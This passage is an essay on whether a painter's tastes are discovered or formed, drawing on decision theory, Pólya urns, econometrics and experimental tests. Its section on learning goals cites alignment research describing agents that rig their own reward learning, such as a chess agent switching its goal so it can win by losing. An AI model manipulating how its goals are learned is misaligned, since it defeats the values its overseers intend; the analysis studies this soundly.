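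Generalised conditioning takes a changed desire as its input and doesn't explain why the desire changed. In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley treats preference change as a matter of judgement and making up one's mind, rather than the mechanical result of desires plus information. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, objects that Bradley's approach is unrealistic and neglects an important mechanism of change.

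Generalised conditioning also covers only people who already have a preference that can change. In later work, Bradley models someone who hasn't formed one as a group of "avatars" who disagree. One avatar of the painter prefers vivid work and another prefers muted, and she makes up her mind when one of them drops out. This resembles self-uncertainty, but a painter who is unsure of her tastes already has a preference to discover, while neither avatar is right about her until she makes up her mind.

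### "I want what I will come to like"

A painter who says on the first morning that she wants to paint pictures she likes may mean pictures that suit a taste she already has and will come to recognise. Or she may mean pictures she will like at the end, whatever her taste is by then. If experience can't change her taste, the same pictures satisfy both meanings, so she needn't decide between them. If she has no relevant taste yet, she can only mean the taste she ends up with. Different pictures may satisfy the two meanings if she already has a taste that experience could replace.

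Suppose she now prefers vivid pictures, and after six weeks of making them she would rate her work 7. She could instead spend those weeks growing fond of plain grey washes, which take ten minutes each, and would then rate them 9, though by her present taste they deserve 2. She should make vivid pictures if she wants to satisfy her present taste, but learn to love the washes if she wants to satisfy whatever taste she ends up with. Under the second aim, taking a pill that made her delight in a blank canvas would be better still. That aim gives her a reason to acquire tastes that are easy to satisfy. She can do so because the process that forms her taste is riggable, meaning that its average result depends on what she chooses to do.

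The same aim can be sensible. Dietrich describes a consumer who maximises the discounted sum of u(bₜ, s(b₁, …, bₜ₋₁)), where bₜ is what she consumes in period t and s is the taste that her earlier consumption has given her. Because she judges each period by the taste she will have in it, she has reason to cultivate a taste for music and to avoid heroin, since in Becker and Murphy's account a harmful addiction makes the same dose less satisfying later. She would miss both reasons if she ignored her future tastes.

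The comparison between 9 and 7 also needs a defence. Ordinary utility numbers represent how one person ranks options and gambles, and their zero and unit are arbitrary, so they don't show that a lover of washes is more satisfied than a lover of vivid pictures. Strohmaier and Messerli report a similar objection by Yoaav Isaacs to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who averages different people's utilities to estimate what an unfamiliar life would be worth to someone. A painter who aims to satisfy her existing taste avoids the problem, because she can rate both kinds of picture on one scale.

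She might add a condition and aim for what she will come to like only if she approves of coming to like it. Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed something similar for life-changing decisions, advising people to consult their preferences about which preferences to have. The condition rules out the pill if the painter would hate to become someone who is content with a blank canvas. But Pettigrew points out that higher-order preferences can change too. After a month of washes she may fully approve of her new taste, and it isn't obvious why her approval on the first morning should count for more. The fixed-aim formation model avoids this problem only by assuming that the higher-order goal doesn't change.

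### Acting in order to find goals

The organisation theorist James March argued for acting before one has a goal in his 1971 essay "The Technology of Foolishness". According to an NYU Stern teaching handout, also titled *The Technology of Foolishness*, March identified three articles of faith in modern society: that purposes exist before action, that people should act consistently with their beliefs and social roles, and that they should decide by working out the probable effects of each option rather than by intuition or tradition. March thought that this left out an important part of intelligent behaviour, which is finding out or developing what one wants. He recommended play, in which people temporarily stop demanding reasons and try things that their present goals don't justify.

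*Entrepreneurial logics for a technology of foolishness* (2005) explains March's argument in terms of two guesses. Anyone who chooses has to guess what will follow from each option and what she will want when it does. People have developed elaborate methods for improving the first guess, and March wanted foolishness to complement them by helping with the second. *March and the pursuit of organizational intelligence* (2020) concludes from his whole career that organisations need both rational procedure and "sensible foolishness", partly because their goals are unstable and inconsistent. Jacobs and Statler's *Toward a Technology of Foolishness* (2006) applies the idea to business strategy, proposing that planners develop scenarios of the future through serious play.

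March's essay fits the goal-formation model best, because he rejects the assumption that a purpose has to come before the action. His talk of guessing is compatible with that model, though it would also suit the discovery model, because a person can guess at a preference that doesn't exist yet, just as she can guess at next year's weather. His advice is harder to place than his view of where goals come from. A painter who plays with colour and ends up wanting vivid pictures has formed a goal without having a standing one. If she has read March and plays in order to acquire a goal worth having, she has a higher-order goal from the start, and the fixed-aim formation model describes her better, even if she makes the same 24 studies.

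## Why can the same record of behaviour fit both?

A painter with a fixed goal and a painter without one can make the same 24 studies. Some models of a fixed goal are observationally equivalent to some models of one that is still forming, so more data of the same kind won't distinguish them. A longer record would probably reveal the difference if the match were a coincidence.

### A goal that fits any behaviour

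In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah shows how to describe any behaviour as the pursuit of a fixed goal. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a be a possible next action. Shah defines a utility U(h, a) that is 1 if the agent would do a after h, and 0 otherwise. The agent's actual behaviour scores 1 at every step and any other action scores 0, so the agent maximises U perfectly.

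Under U, the painter earns a point each time she makes the kind of study she would actually make at that stage. Her own way of working earns 24 points, and any departure from it earns at most 23. The same method works equally well for a painter who forms a goal or one who drifts. If she tosses a coin before each study, U can give a point for either kind, so tossing the coin scores as well as anything else she could do.

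The argument assumes only that a goal may refer to the whole history, including the agent's own actions. If we accept this, everyone has had one goal throughout, so the claim that the painter had one rules nothing out. The claim also doesn't help us predict what she will do, because we can't write down U until we know what she would do. To give the claim content, we have to restrict the form a goal can take.

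We could require that her goal concern only results, not the route to them. Suppose she swaps a tube of red for blue, blue for green and green for red, and pays a penny each time. If she cares only about which tube she has and would rather have more money than less, the swaps make no sense, since she ends up with the red she started with and threepence less. If her goal can also concern the route, she might like making that series of swaps.

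We could also require that she value the same result equally whenever it comes. In the ten-session example, the discovery model allowed only three of the 1,024 possible sequences because a session's worth depended only on its kind and on a taste that stayed the same in all ten. If its worth could also depend on the date, each sequence would be optimal for some reward function, namely the one that gives 1 to the kind she made in each session and 0 to the other.

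Neither requirement separates discovery from formation. Becker and Murphy's consumer has a utility function that never changes, although past consumption alters what she enjoys. To rule her out as a case of discovery, we need the discovery model's own requirement that the painter's taste θ not depend on which studies she has made. The distinction depends mostly on this requirement, which we assume about the painter rather than infer from her record.

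Choices between gambles would narrow down her possible goals further. Shah notes that most of the axioms behind expected utility concern lotteries, so in a world without chance the axioms require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes.

### An urn that imitates a fixed taste

Even under these restrictions, a taste that forms over time can look exactly like one that was there all along. Suppose an urn starts with one vivid ball and one muted ball. For each study, the painter draws a ball at random, makes a study of that kind, and returns the ball along with another of the same kind. This is called a Pólya urn. If the share of vivid balls represents the strength of her taste for vivid work, she starts with no preference, and each vivid study strengthens that taste.

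The sequence vivid, vivid, muted has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The first draw is vivid with probability 1/2. The urn then holds two vivid balls and one muted, so the second draw is vivid with probability 2/3. It then holds three vivid and one muted, so the third is muted with probability 1/4.

Now take a painter whose taste never changes. Her propensity p is drawn at random before she starts, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and each study is then vivid with probability p, regardless of the others. Given p, the sequence has probability p²(1 − p). Averaged over all values of p, this is 1/3 − 1/4, which is also 1/12.

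The two painters match on every other sequence too. Any particular sequence of n studies has k vivid ones and m muted ones. The urn holds 2, 3, …, n + 1 balls at successive draws, so the denominators of the draw probabilities multiply to (n + 1)!. At each vivid draw, the urn holds one more vivid ball than the number of vivid studies she has already made, so the numerators for the vivid draws are 1, 2, …, k. Those for the muted draws are 1, 2, …, m. The sequence therefore has probability k! m! / (n + 1)!, whatever its order.

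For the fixed taste, let p and n other numbers be chosen at random between 0 and 1, with one of the n numbers for each study. A study is vivid if its number is below p. Given p, each study is vivid with probability p, as in the model. All (n + 1)! rankings of the numbers are equally likely. The sequence occurs in the k! m! rankings that place the numbers for its k vivid studies below p and those for the other m studies above p, so its probability is again k! m! / (n + 1)!.

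Her actual sequence, with 18 vivid studies and six muted, therefore has a probability of one in 3,364,900 under both models, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. Records from a thousand painters wouldn't help either, because both models predict that every number of vivid studies from none to 24 is equally common.

After k vivid studies out of n, the next one is vivid with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) for both painters. For the urn painter, this fraction is the share of vivid balls, which is her taste at that moment. The other painter's taste, p, has been fixed since the first morning. If she starts with no idea what p is and learns about it by noticing what she feels like painting, the fraction is her average estimate of p. It rises from 0.5 after the first fortnight to 0.61 after the second and 0.73 at the end, so the same record fits a painter whose taste for vivid studies is growing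 and one who is raising her estimate of a fixed taste.

Bruno de Finetti proved a more general result about exchangeable sequences, which are sequences whose probability stays the same when their members are rearranged, as in the urn. His theorem states that any infinite exchangeable sequence of two kinds of event has the same probabilities as one made by drawing a fixed p from some distribution, then making each event the first kind with probability p, independently of the others. So any account of a forming taste in which the order of the studies doesn't affect their probability has a counterpart in which the taste is fixed. Dietrich's linear rule for entrenched tastes is another such account. A painter who starts at 0.5 with strength 4, and makes a vivid study with probability equal to her current taste, behaves like an urn that starts with two balls of each colour.

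The urn painter had no fixed taste to begin with, even though her share of vivid balls settles towards a limit as she goes on and her choices look like independent draws with that limit as their probability. Nothing in the urn on the first morning determines the limit. An identical urn would probably reach a different one, whereas a painter with a fixed p would settle at the same level every time she started again. Repeating the six weeks could therefore help tell the two painters apart, but she lives through them only once.

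The equivalence fails where order matters. If the painter adds two extra balls after a vivid draw but only one after a muted draw, vivid then muted has probability 1/2 × 1/4, or 1/8, while muted then vivid has probability 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6. No fixed p can produce that difference. Habits that fade with time, like those of Becker and Murphy's consumers, also depend on order. The equivalence also fails for some finite sequences. A painter who makes one study of each kind in random order and then stops has an exchangeable record, but no fixed p would guarantee one of each.

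Neither the simple urn nor a fixed propensity fits the painter's record very well. Her last eight studies were all vivid. If order were irrelevant, the chance of all six muted studies coming before them would be about 6 per cent. The late run may reflect a trend, which neither model produces.

These two painters also follow their inclinations instead of planning, so the comparison concerns where a taste came from and leaves open whether a goal governed the work. A small change to the ten-session example gives an equivalence between painters who do plan. In that example, chance had already settled whether vivid work suited her. Suppose instead that her first vivid session settles it, with even odds that she loves vivid work from then on or gets nothing from it. She can still expect 7.7 if she tries vivid work first and 6.0 if she stays with muted work, so she makes the same choices, and her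 delights and disappointments have the same probabilities as before. This change turns the discovery model into a fixed-aim formation model. The two models differ only in when chance settles her taste, and no record of her sessions shows when that was, even if it includes how much she enjoyed each one.

### Goals that an agent can steer

In that example the painter can't affect the odds of ending up with either taste. An agent that can affect those odds may have a reason to do so. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent with no values would have no motivation to learn any, so an agent that learns values must already have some, and these can influence which values it comes to hold.

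*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies when this happens. In its example, a child who will want to be either a banker or a doctor asks one parent and adopts whichever goal that parent names. Banking is easier to succeed at, so a child who wants to be a banker can expect a reward of 10, and one who wants to be a doctor can expect 1. The child's beliefs about what the parents would say determine what kind of process this is.

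| What the parents would say | Chance of wanting banking after asking the mother | Chance after asking the father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the same, with banker and doctor equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable, and so unriggable |
| Either answer, with the two parents independent | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother banker, father doctor, for certain | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

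The process is riggable when the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father is certain to say "doctor", because the child determines the result by choosing which parent to ask, and there is nothing to learn. A process is influenceable if we can't describe it as learning a fact about the world that is already settled. When the parents always agree, the settled fact is their shared answer, and it doesn't matter which parent the child asks.

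There can be no such fact if the parents' answers are independent, because the parents could then disagree. Suppose the mother would say banker and the father doctor, in a world that had already fixed the child's proper goal. A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain to want banking, whatever the father would have said, so banking must be the proper goal in that world. But a child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes certain to want medicine, so medicine must be the proper goal too, which contradicts the assumption of a single fixed goal.

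An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable because a Bayesian learner's probabilities don't change on average when she sees new evidence. The painter who began with even odds about her taste had a 60 per cent chance of being delighted by a vivid study, which would raise her probability for vivid to 2/3, and a 40 per cent chance of being disappointed, which would lower it to 1/4. Her expected probability after the study is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.5, the same as before. She can choose which evidence to look for, but she can't expect it to raise or lower her probability on average.

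Unriggable processes in general obey the same rule. Write e(h) for the agent's expected final reward function after a history h, with each possible reward function weighted by its probability. If the process is unriggable, e(h) is the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on, including any policy that starts with a given action a. Averaging over the observations o that might follow a gives

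e(h) = Σ P(o | h, a) e(hao),

where the sum runs over all possible observations and hao is the history h followed by a and o. This is the martingale condition: for every action, today's expected goal equals the average of tomorrow's.

The painter's urn satisfies this condition as long as she draws blindly. From a share of 1/2, her taste for vivid work moves to 2/3 or 1/3 with equal probability, so the average is still 1/2. But if she looks into the urn and picks a vivid ball on purpose, the share rises to 2/3 for certain. So a habit can look exactly like learning while she follows her inclinations, but become riggable once she or an experimenter chooses studies for their effect on her taste.

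### From an unriggable process to a settled fact

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart. The counterpart gives each observation the same probability as the original does and leads to the same expected reward function after every complete history. An agent's best policy depends only on these probabilities and expected reward functions, so it behaves identically in both cases. Even the child with independent parents, whose proper goal seemed contradictory, has a counterpart who is learning a settled fact.

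The proof constructs the settled goal from the answers to questions, including those the agent never asks. Let B be the banker's reward function and D the doctor's. Before asking anyone, the child expects ½B + ½D. For each parent who would say "banker", the proof adds ½B − ½D, the change that hearing the answer would make to the child's expectation. For each parent who would say "doctor", it adds the reverse. The settled goal is 1½B − ½D if both parents would say "banker", and ½B + ½D if they would disagree.

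Suppose the child asks the mother and she says banker. The father is equally likely to have either answer in mind, so the child averages 1½B − ½D and ½B + ½D and gets B. The father's possible contributions cancel, and the martingale condition ensures that unasked questions cancel in this way in every unriggable process.

The settled goals are peculiar, though, because a child whose parents both favour banking would always have had a goal that gives success as a doctor negative value. Other settled goals would also fit the behaviour equally well. For example, the goal could be 2B when both parents favour banking, 2D when both favour medicine, and nothing when they disagree. So even if the child really was learning a settled fact, this evidence could not show which one.

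Sometimes the counterpart also needs impossible worlds. Suppose the parents write down their answers, the child chooses which parent to follow, and both answers are then revealed. The child now knows what each parent wrote, so no unasked question is left to average over. Armstrong and colleagues restore the equivalence by adding twelve worlds to the original four. In the extra worlds, the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. These effects cancel out, so the probabilities of the child's observations stay the same. Someone who thinks choices can't alter the past can reject this account, but her reason comes from her view of causation rather than from anything the child did.

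A chess example shows something else that the equivalence omits. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent normally wants its own side to win. Before the toss, it can press a switch that reverses its goal but doesn't change its side. Whether or not it presses the switch, it is equally likely to end up wanting white or black to win, so the process is unriggable. Yet the agent should press the switch, because it will then want its own side to lose, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

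The averages don't measure whether the agent's goal matches the side it is playing. The theorem still guarantees that an agent learning a settled fact could behave identically, but here too the construction requires strange worlds where the coin would fall differently if the agent pressed the switch. A painter could face a similar choice if a lottery gave her either vivid or muted paints, along with a teacher who would train her to love them. If she swapped the teachers, she would still have an even chance of each taste, but she would always love the paints she didn't have.

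The theorem doesn't cover riggable processes, which can produce behaviour that an agent learning a settled fact would have no reason to show. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career follows. The child still asks her, because doing so brings a reward of 9 instead of 1. In a simulation by Armstrong and colleagues, an agent that knew what the mother would say made a detour to hear it, because only her actual answer would make banking its goal. It earned 9.5, although going straight to the money would have earned it 9.9. When both parents were certain to say doctor, another agent avoided asking either of them and went for the money.

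If we allow goals about whole histories, even these agents have a fixed goal. For each complete history, we add up the rewards given to it by the reward functions the agent might end up with, weighting each reward by the probability of its function. The result is a single unchanging reward function, which the agent maximises from the start. Armstrong and colleagues note that we can't tell from this function whether the process behind it was riggable. Shah's recipe has the same problem, and the solution is again to restrict what can count as a goal.

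### Choosing the simpler account

Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this rule won't work for preferences in general, so it may not settle the painter's case.

They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns her rewards into behaviour and includes her biases and mistakes. An observer who knows her entire policy π has to find a pair for which p(R) = π. Any reward function can belong to such a pair, because some planner ignores the reward and always produces π. The painter may love vivid work and pursue it competently, or hate it and be extremely bad at avoiding it.

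Their argument assumes a fixed reward function, but it extends easily to the question of whether her reward function was fixed. Her behaviour changed over the six weeks. An observer can explain this by a change in the planner, as in the discovery model, where her beliefs improve, or by a change in the reward function.

To measure simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They then identify three absurd pairs that are almost as simple as any pair could be:

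- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 otherwise
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function

The middle pair contains Shah's utility function, written differently. All three pairs are simple because any program for a correct pair can also compute π, by applying the planner to the reward, and a few more lines turn π into one of the absurd pairs. So no correct pair can be much simpler than these three. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few symbols, so the hypothesis that a painter loves vivid work is about as simple as the hypothesis that she hates it and always acts against her own wishes.

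Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a reasonable pair is more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable pair has to distinguish her mistakes from her preferences in every situation. For instance, if irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, the pair has to specify by how much. The absurd pairs contain hardly any such information, because she never makes a mistake in the first two and always does in the third.

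The conjecture is the weakest step, and its defence is only informal. A reasonable pair may be very complex and still be part of the shortest program that produces the painter's behaviour. If her brain contains something like tastes and a method of pursuing them, the shortest program for π may well compute both, and the absurd pairs would then be slightly longer because they have to compute π first. The measure also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair is a single symbol, and no agreed definition of a reasonable language rules this out. But these objections help only a little, because a difference of a few symbols would still decide whether we conclude that the painter loved vivid work or hated it.

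Another objection is that the argument would undermine physics too. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and an absurd pair could combine an empty initial state with a law that lists everything that ever happens. Simplicity seems to serve physicists well, so perhaps it would serve here. But the cases differ in what the division is for. Someone who only wants to predict the painter can use any pair that yields π, however absurd. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* explains that someone who wants to satisfy a person's preferences needs the right division, which prediction can't identify because all the pairs predict equally well.

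More evidence about the painter's behaviour cannot exclude the absurd pairs on its own. If she says that she wasted a month on muted studies, the remark seems to show what she wanted and where she went wrong. But the remark is also behaviour, and an absurd pair can reproduce it along with everything else she does. To treat it as evidence about her goals, we have to assume that she is sincere and knows her own mind. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a preference or a mistake and do not follow from observation alone.

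If we compare only the models we take seriously, instead of searching through all possible pairs, simplicity is a fairer test, but it still doesn't settle the choice between the urn and the fixed propensity. A program for the urn keeps two counts, draws in proportion to them and adds one to the count for the option drawn. A program for the fixed propensity draws p once and then makes each choice with that probability, and if it also tracks what the painter believes about p, it needs the same two counts. Either program could be slightly shorter, depending on the programming language. Statisticians also use a version of Occam's razor that penalises a flexible model for spreading its probability over too many possible records. On that test the two models tie exactly, because they give the same probability to each record.

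People often agree when they judge one another's preferences and mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they must share some normative assumptions. But they don't share all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about which choice was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Someone who assumes that a painter who delights in her first vivid study would have delighted in one a year earlier will read her record as discovery, while someone who assumes that people come to love what they work at will read the same 24 studies as the formation of a taste.

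## Which experiments could separate them?

People who have done something before are more likely to do it again. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) distinguishes two explanations. Doing it may have changed their preferences or circumstances, so that an otherwise identical person who hadn't done it would now behave differently, which Heckman calls true state dependence. Or people may differ in some lasting way that the researcher hasn't measured, and their past behaviour is only evidence of that difference. Heckman calls this spurious state dependence.

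Suppose half the painters in a group choose to make a vivid painting 80 per cent of the time, the other half do so 20 per cent of the time, and these rates never change. Of the painters whose last painting was vivid, 68 per cent will make another vivid one next, compared with 32 per cent of those whose last painting was muted. A researcher who pooled all the records might conclude that making a vivid painting makes a painter more likely to make another, even though no painter's rate has changed.

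Heckman uses unemployment to illustrate why this matters. The economist Edmund Phelps argued that short-term measures against unemployment also reduce it in the long run, because people who stay in work keep gaining experience. Cripps and Tarling assumed instead that some people are more prone to unemployment than others, and that a spell of unemployment doesn't raise a person's risk of another. If so, the measures have no lasting effect.

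Heckman also explains the distinction with urns. People may have urns with different contents that never change, or they may start with identical urns and gain red balls whenever they draw red. To tell these cases apart, he recommends studying long histories of the same people, with a separate baseline for each person. This works for his urn because drawing black adds nothing, so the order of the draws helps distinguish the two cases. It doesn't work for the painter's Pólya urn, which gains a ball after either colour is drawn, because its draws are indistinguishable from those of a fixed propensity however long the history is.

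Learning about oneself counts as true state dependence. A painter who finds out in her first vivid session that vivid work suits her will behave differently from an otherwise identical painter who never had that session, even though neither painter's taste has changed. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019) make the same distinction in *Dynamic Random Utility*. They study choices that only reveal a person's tastes, as when someone's 2016 vote helps predict their 2020 vote, and they set aside both habit formation and learning from one's own choices. (Their theory does cover someone whose tastes are fixed but unknown to her, but the information she gets about them doesn't depend on what she chooses.) *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) allows past choices both to reveal preferences and to alter how they develop.

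So an experiment that shows only that experience matters can't distinguish the discovery model from its rivals. It also has to show whether the experience taught the painter what her taste already was or changed it.

### Assigning the experience

When painters choose their own work, those who make the most vivid studies probably already preferred vivid work, and those who find it disappointing soon stop. A researcher who questions only the painters still making vivid studies after a month will find them fonder of vivid work than beginners are, even if nobody's taste has changed. If she assigns vivid sessions by coin toss, the painters with and without them start with the same tastes on average, apart from chance, so later differences between the groups must come from the sessions.

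Assigning studies can distinguish even the urn painter from the painter with a fixed propensity, although both are equally likely to produce any given record when they choose for themselves. Suppose an experimenter assigns each painter eight vivid studies. If assigned studies add balls just as chosen ones do, the urn painter ends with nine vivid balls out of ten, so her taste for vivid work is 0.9. The other painter learns about her propensity by noticing what she feels like painting, and she learns nothing about that from following instructions. Her average estimate of her propensity for vivid work therefore stays at 0.5.

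Most people also learn from work they didn't choose, because they notice whether they enjoy it. Suppose an experimenter assigns a course of vivid sessions to each of a hundred novices, who all estimate a 0.5 chance that vivid work suits them. The course goes well for 90% of the people whom vivid work suits and for 10% of the others. If the discovery model is right and the novices' estimates are accurate, the course will go well for about half of them. By Bayes' rule, these novices will raise their estimates to 0.9 and the rest will lower theirs to 0.1, so the mean will stay at about 0.5.

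If exposure makes learners like vivid work instead, all hundred may end at 0.7. Without that effect, the mean for a hundred learners would fall between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95 per cent of such experiments, so a mean of 0.7 would be very hard to attribute to chance. If another hundred novices took a muted course and ended at 0.3 for vivid work, the process would be riggable, because the experimenter could set the average by choosing the course.

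That range assumes the novices' tastes are independent. If they are all unsure about the same thing, such as whether a new brand of vivid paint is pleasant to use, they may all find that it is and move to 0.9 together. Each would then have learned a fact that was already settled, and the hundred novices would provide little more evidence than one. Running the experiment with several brands and teachers would reduce the problem.

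The experimenter also has to measure what the novices expect, not only what they choose. Suppose sessions are worth the same to each novice as in the ten-session example, where muted work yields a certain 0.6. All hundred would choose muted work if offered one last session before the course. If offered it afterwards, the fifty or so at 0.9 would choose vivid work. The share choosing vivid work rises from zero to about half, although the mean expectation hasn't changed and nobody has acquired a new taste.

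A steady mean doesn't prove the discovery model, however. As in the altered ten-session example, chance might settle each novice's taste early in the course instead of beforehand, with even odds. The result would be the same as under discovery, with half the novices at 0.9 and half at 0.1, and their enjoyment wouldn't distinguish the two models either. Armstrong and colleagues would call this process unriggable but influenceable. The assigned course can therefore detect exposure that pushes people in a predictable direction, but not exposure that settles their tastes by chance.

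### Changes that the novice foresees

A novice who knows that people tend to like what they see often may give a 0.5 chance that vivid work suits her today and a 0.7 chance that it will suit her when the course ends. If her answer at the end of the course is 0.7, her forecast was right even though her taste changed. The experimenter should therefore ask about both dates on the first morning. On the discovery model, her taste will be the same on both dates, so the two answers should be equal.

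The philosopher Frank Arntzenius turns this kind of consistency into a requirement of rationality. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, calls the requirement Desire Reflection and writes it as

Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X)),

where Des₁(X) is how desirable X is to a person now, Des₂(X) is how desirable it will be to her later, and E₁ is the average she expects now. This is the martingale condition as a rule for what people ought to want, and it is modelled on a rule for beliefs by Bas van Fraassen. Arntzenius supports it with the example of someone with a standing order for orange juice. She would pay ten cents today to switch the order for the day after tomorrow to coffee, but she knows that tomorrow she will pay ten cents to switch it back. She could save the money by leaving the order alone, as Arntzenius admits, but he still finds something worrying in a reversal that she can foresee.

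Desire Reflection permits foreseeable changes of taste. A person may prefer bananas today and know that she will prefer oranges tomorrow, as long as she already wants an orange for tomorrow's lunch. A novice who expects to love vivid work by the end of the course satisfies the rule if she already wants vivid paints for that date. The fixed-aim formation model is therefore compatible with Desire Reflection. She would break the rule if she preferred to book a muted commission for that date despite knowing that she will prefer a vivid one by then.

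Breaking the rule in this way is less clearly irrational. For his argument, Arntzenius needs only the weaker rule that updating on evidence should not by itself produce such a conflict. He imagines a friend who shares your initial beliefs and your values, learns something more, and may tell you only what to do. You should follow the friend's advice, and your better-informed future self is in the same position. But a future self with a new goal doesn't share your values, so the argument gives the painter no reason to defer to that self. *Desire Reflection*, a reply to Arntzenius, outlines a proof that the rule for beliefs implies a form of the rule for desires, if we exclude things like knocks on the head. If a painter's beliefs satisfy the rule for beliefs but her desires foreseeably shift, something other than learning has probably changed her desires.

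Arntzenius notes that some people doubt whether strengths of desire can be compared across times. The experiment partly avoids this by asking for the probability of a yes-or-no fact, since 0.7 means the same thing on any date. It still relies on the novice meaning the same thing by "suits me" throughout.

### Changing one's mind too much or too little

Even if the mean stays at 0.5, the novices may change their minds in a way that learning doesn't explain. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proposes a test that compares how far people's beliefs move with how much certainty they gain. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability. The uncertainty of a probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and zero at certainty. For a Bayesian learner, average movement equals the average reduction in uncertainty.

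The proof is short. If she goes from p to q in one step, her movement minus her reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

She knows p before the step, and by the martingale condition q equals p on average, so the right-hand side is zero on average. The same holds for any number of steps. The experimenter doesn't need to find out what each session taught the novice, which would be very hard.

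A novice's probability might go from 0.5 to 0.9, then to 0.1, and back to 0.9. Her movement is 0.16 + 0.64 + 0.64, or 1.44, but her uncertainty falls by only 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09. She could still be a learner who met very misleading evidence. A learner at 0.9 has at most a one in nine chance of falling to 0.1, because a higher chance would bring her expected probability below 0.9 even if it rose to 1 in every other case. Similar limits on the other two steps mean the whole path has a probability of at most 0.7 per cent. Among a hundred learners, there could still be roughly an even chance that at least one would follow it.

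The path therefore refutes learning only if it is typical of the novices, in which case their average movement would be about nine times their average reduction in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin also work out when one person's record is suspicious on its own. If she starts at 0.5 and eventually becomes certain, they can prove that the chance of her total movement exceeding about 2.07 is below 5 per cent, and they believe the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. A movement of 1.44 is above the cutoff they believe in but below the one they can prove.

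Tastes that follow recent experience could produce such swings. If the experimenter alternates vivid and muted fortnights, and each novice comes to like whatever she has just been making, her reports will keep going up and down. A learner's reports should swing less as evidence builds up, because each new session is a smaller part of the total.

A single step from 0.5 can never fail the test, because 2p − 1 is then zero. If all hundred novices go from 0.5 to 0.7, their movement is 0.04 and their uncertainty also falls by 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21. They pass even though the mean has shifted, so the experimenter has to check the mean separately. A second report also helps to detect the shift. If all the novices go on from 0.7 to 0.9, their total movement is 0.08, but their uncertainty has fallen by 0.16. Steadily growing liking therefore produces too little movement for the fall in uncertainty.

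The test also needs a scale with known limits. If the experimenter asks how much a novice expects to enjoy vivid work and sets no upper or lower limit, learning can explain any sequence of answers. Her expectation could swing up and down many times, with each swing balanced by a tiny chance of discovering that vivid work is wonderful or unbearable. Augenblick and Rabin show that if she also reports how uncertain she is, the average movement in her expectation again equals the average fall in the variance she assigns to the value.

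### The same sessions in a different order

When someone learns a fixed fact from separate pieces of evidence, the order of the evidence doesn't affect what they end up believing. In the painter's first example, each delight doubled her odds that vivid work suited her and each disappointment cut them to a third. Starting from even odds, two delights and a disappointment in any order bring her to 4 to 3, or 57 per cent. An experimenter can't assign delights, but she can randomly assign groups of novices to take the same sessions in different orders. If each session's result depends only on the novice's fixed taste and on chance, every group should end with the same spread of beliefs.

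A fading habit gives a different prediction. The painter's familiarity with strong colour halved after each session, then rose by 1 if the session was vivid. If she starts with none, her familiarity is 0.75 after two vivid sessions followed by a muted one, but 1.5 if the muted session comes first. By the earlier formula, the next vivid session is worth 0.5 to her in the first case and 0.8 in the second. Since a muted session is worth 0.6, she would choose muted work in the first case and vivid work in the second.

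Some models of forming tastes also ignore order, such as the Pólya urn and Dietrich's linear rule, so finding no order effect doesn't rule them out. Finding an effect isn't conclusive either, because people may remember recent sessions better, and they may enjoy strong colour more after a week of greys. Zhao's *Pseudo-Bayesian updating* studies people who receive only rough information, such as that one event is at least as likely as another. Zhao's axiom is that order shouldn't matter when the pieces of information neither reinforce nor contradict each other, so it may matter when they do. A novice who preferred vivid work on Monday and muted work on Tuesday has rough information that is contradictory in this way.

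The choice of pictures in each session also matters. Suppose a novice has made only large vivid pictures, each worth 10 to her, and credits colour and size with 5 each. She then makes a small vivid picture and finds it worth only 3. She concludes that the colour is worth 3 and the size 7, so her estimated liking for large canvases has risen from 5 to 7 after a session that didn't include one. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, show how such inferences can make fixed tastes look like preferences that people construct as they go. They also show that more experience doesn't necessarily improve learning if the same things always come together. In their model, people learn most when they experience one good at a time, so the experimenter should vary colour and size separately.

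### Copies of one agent

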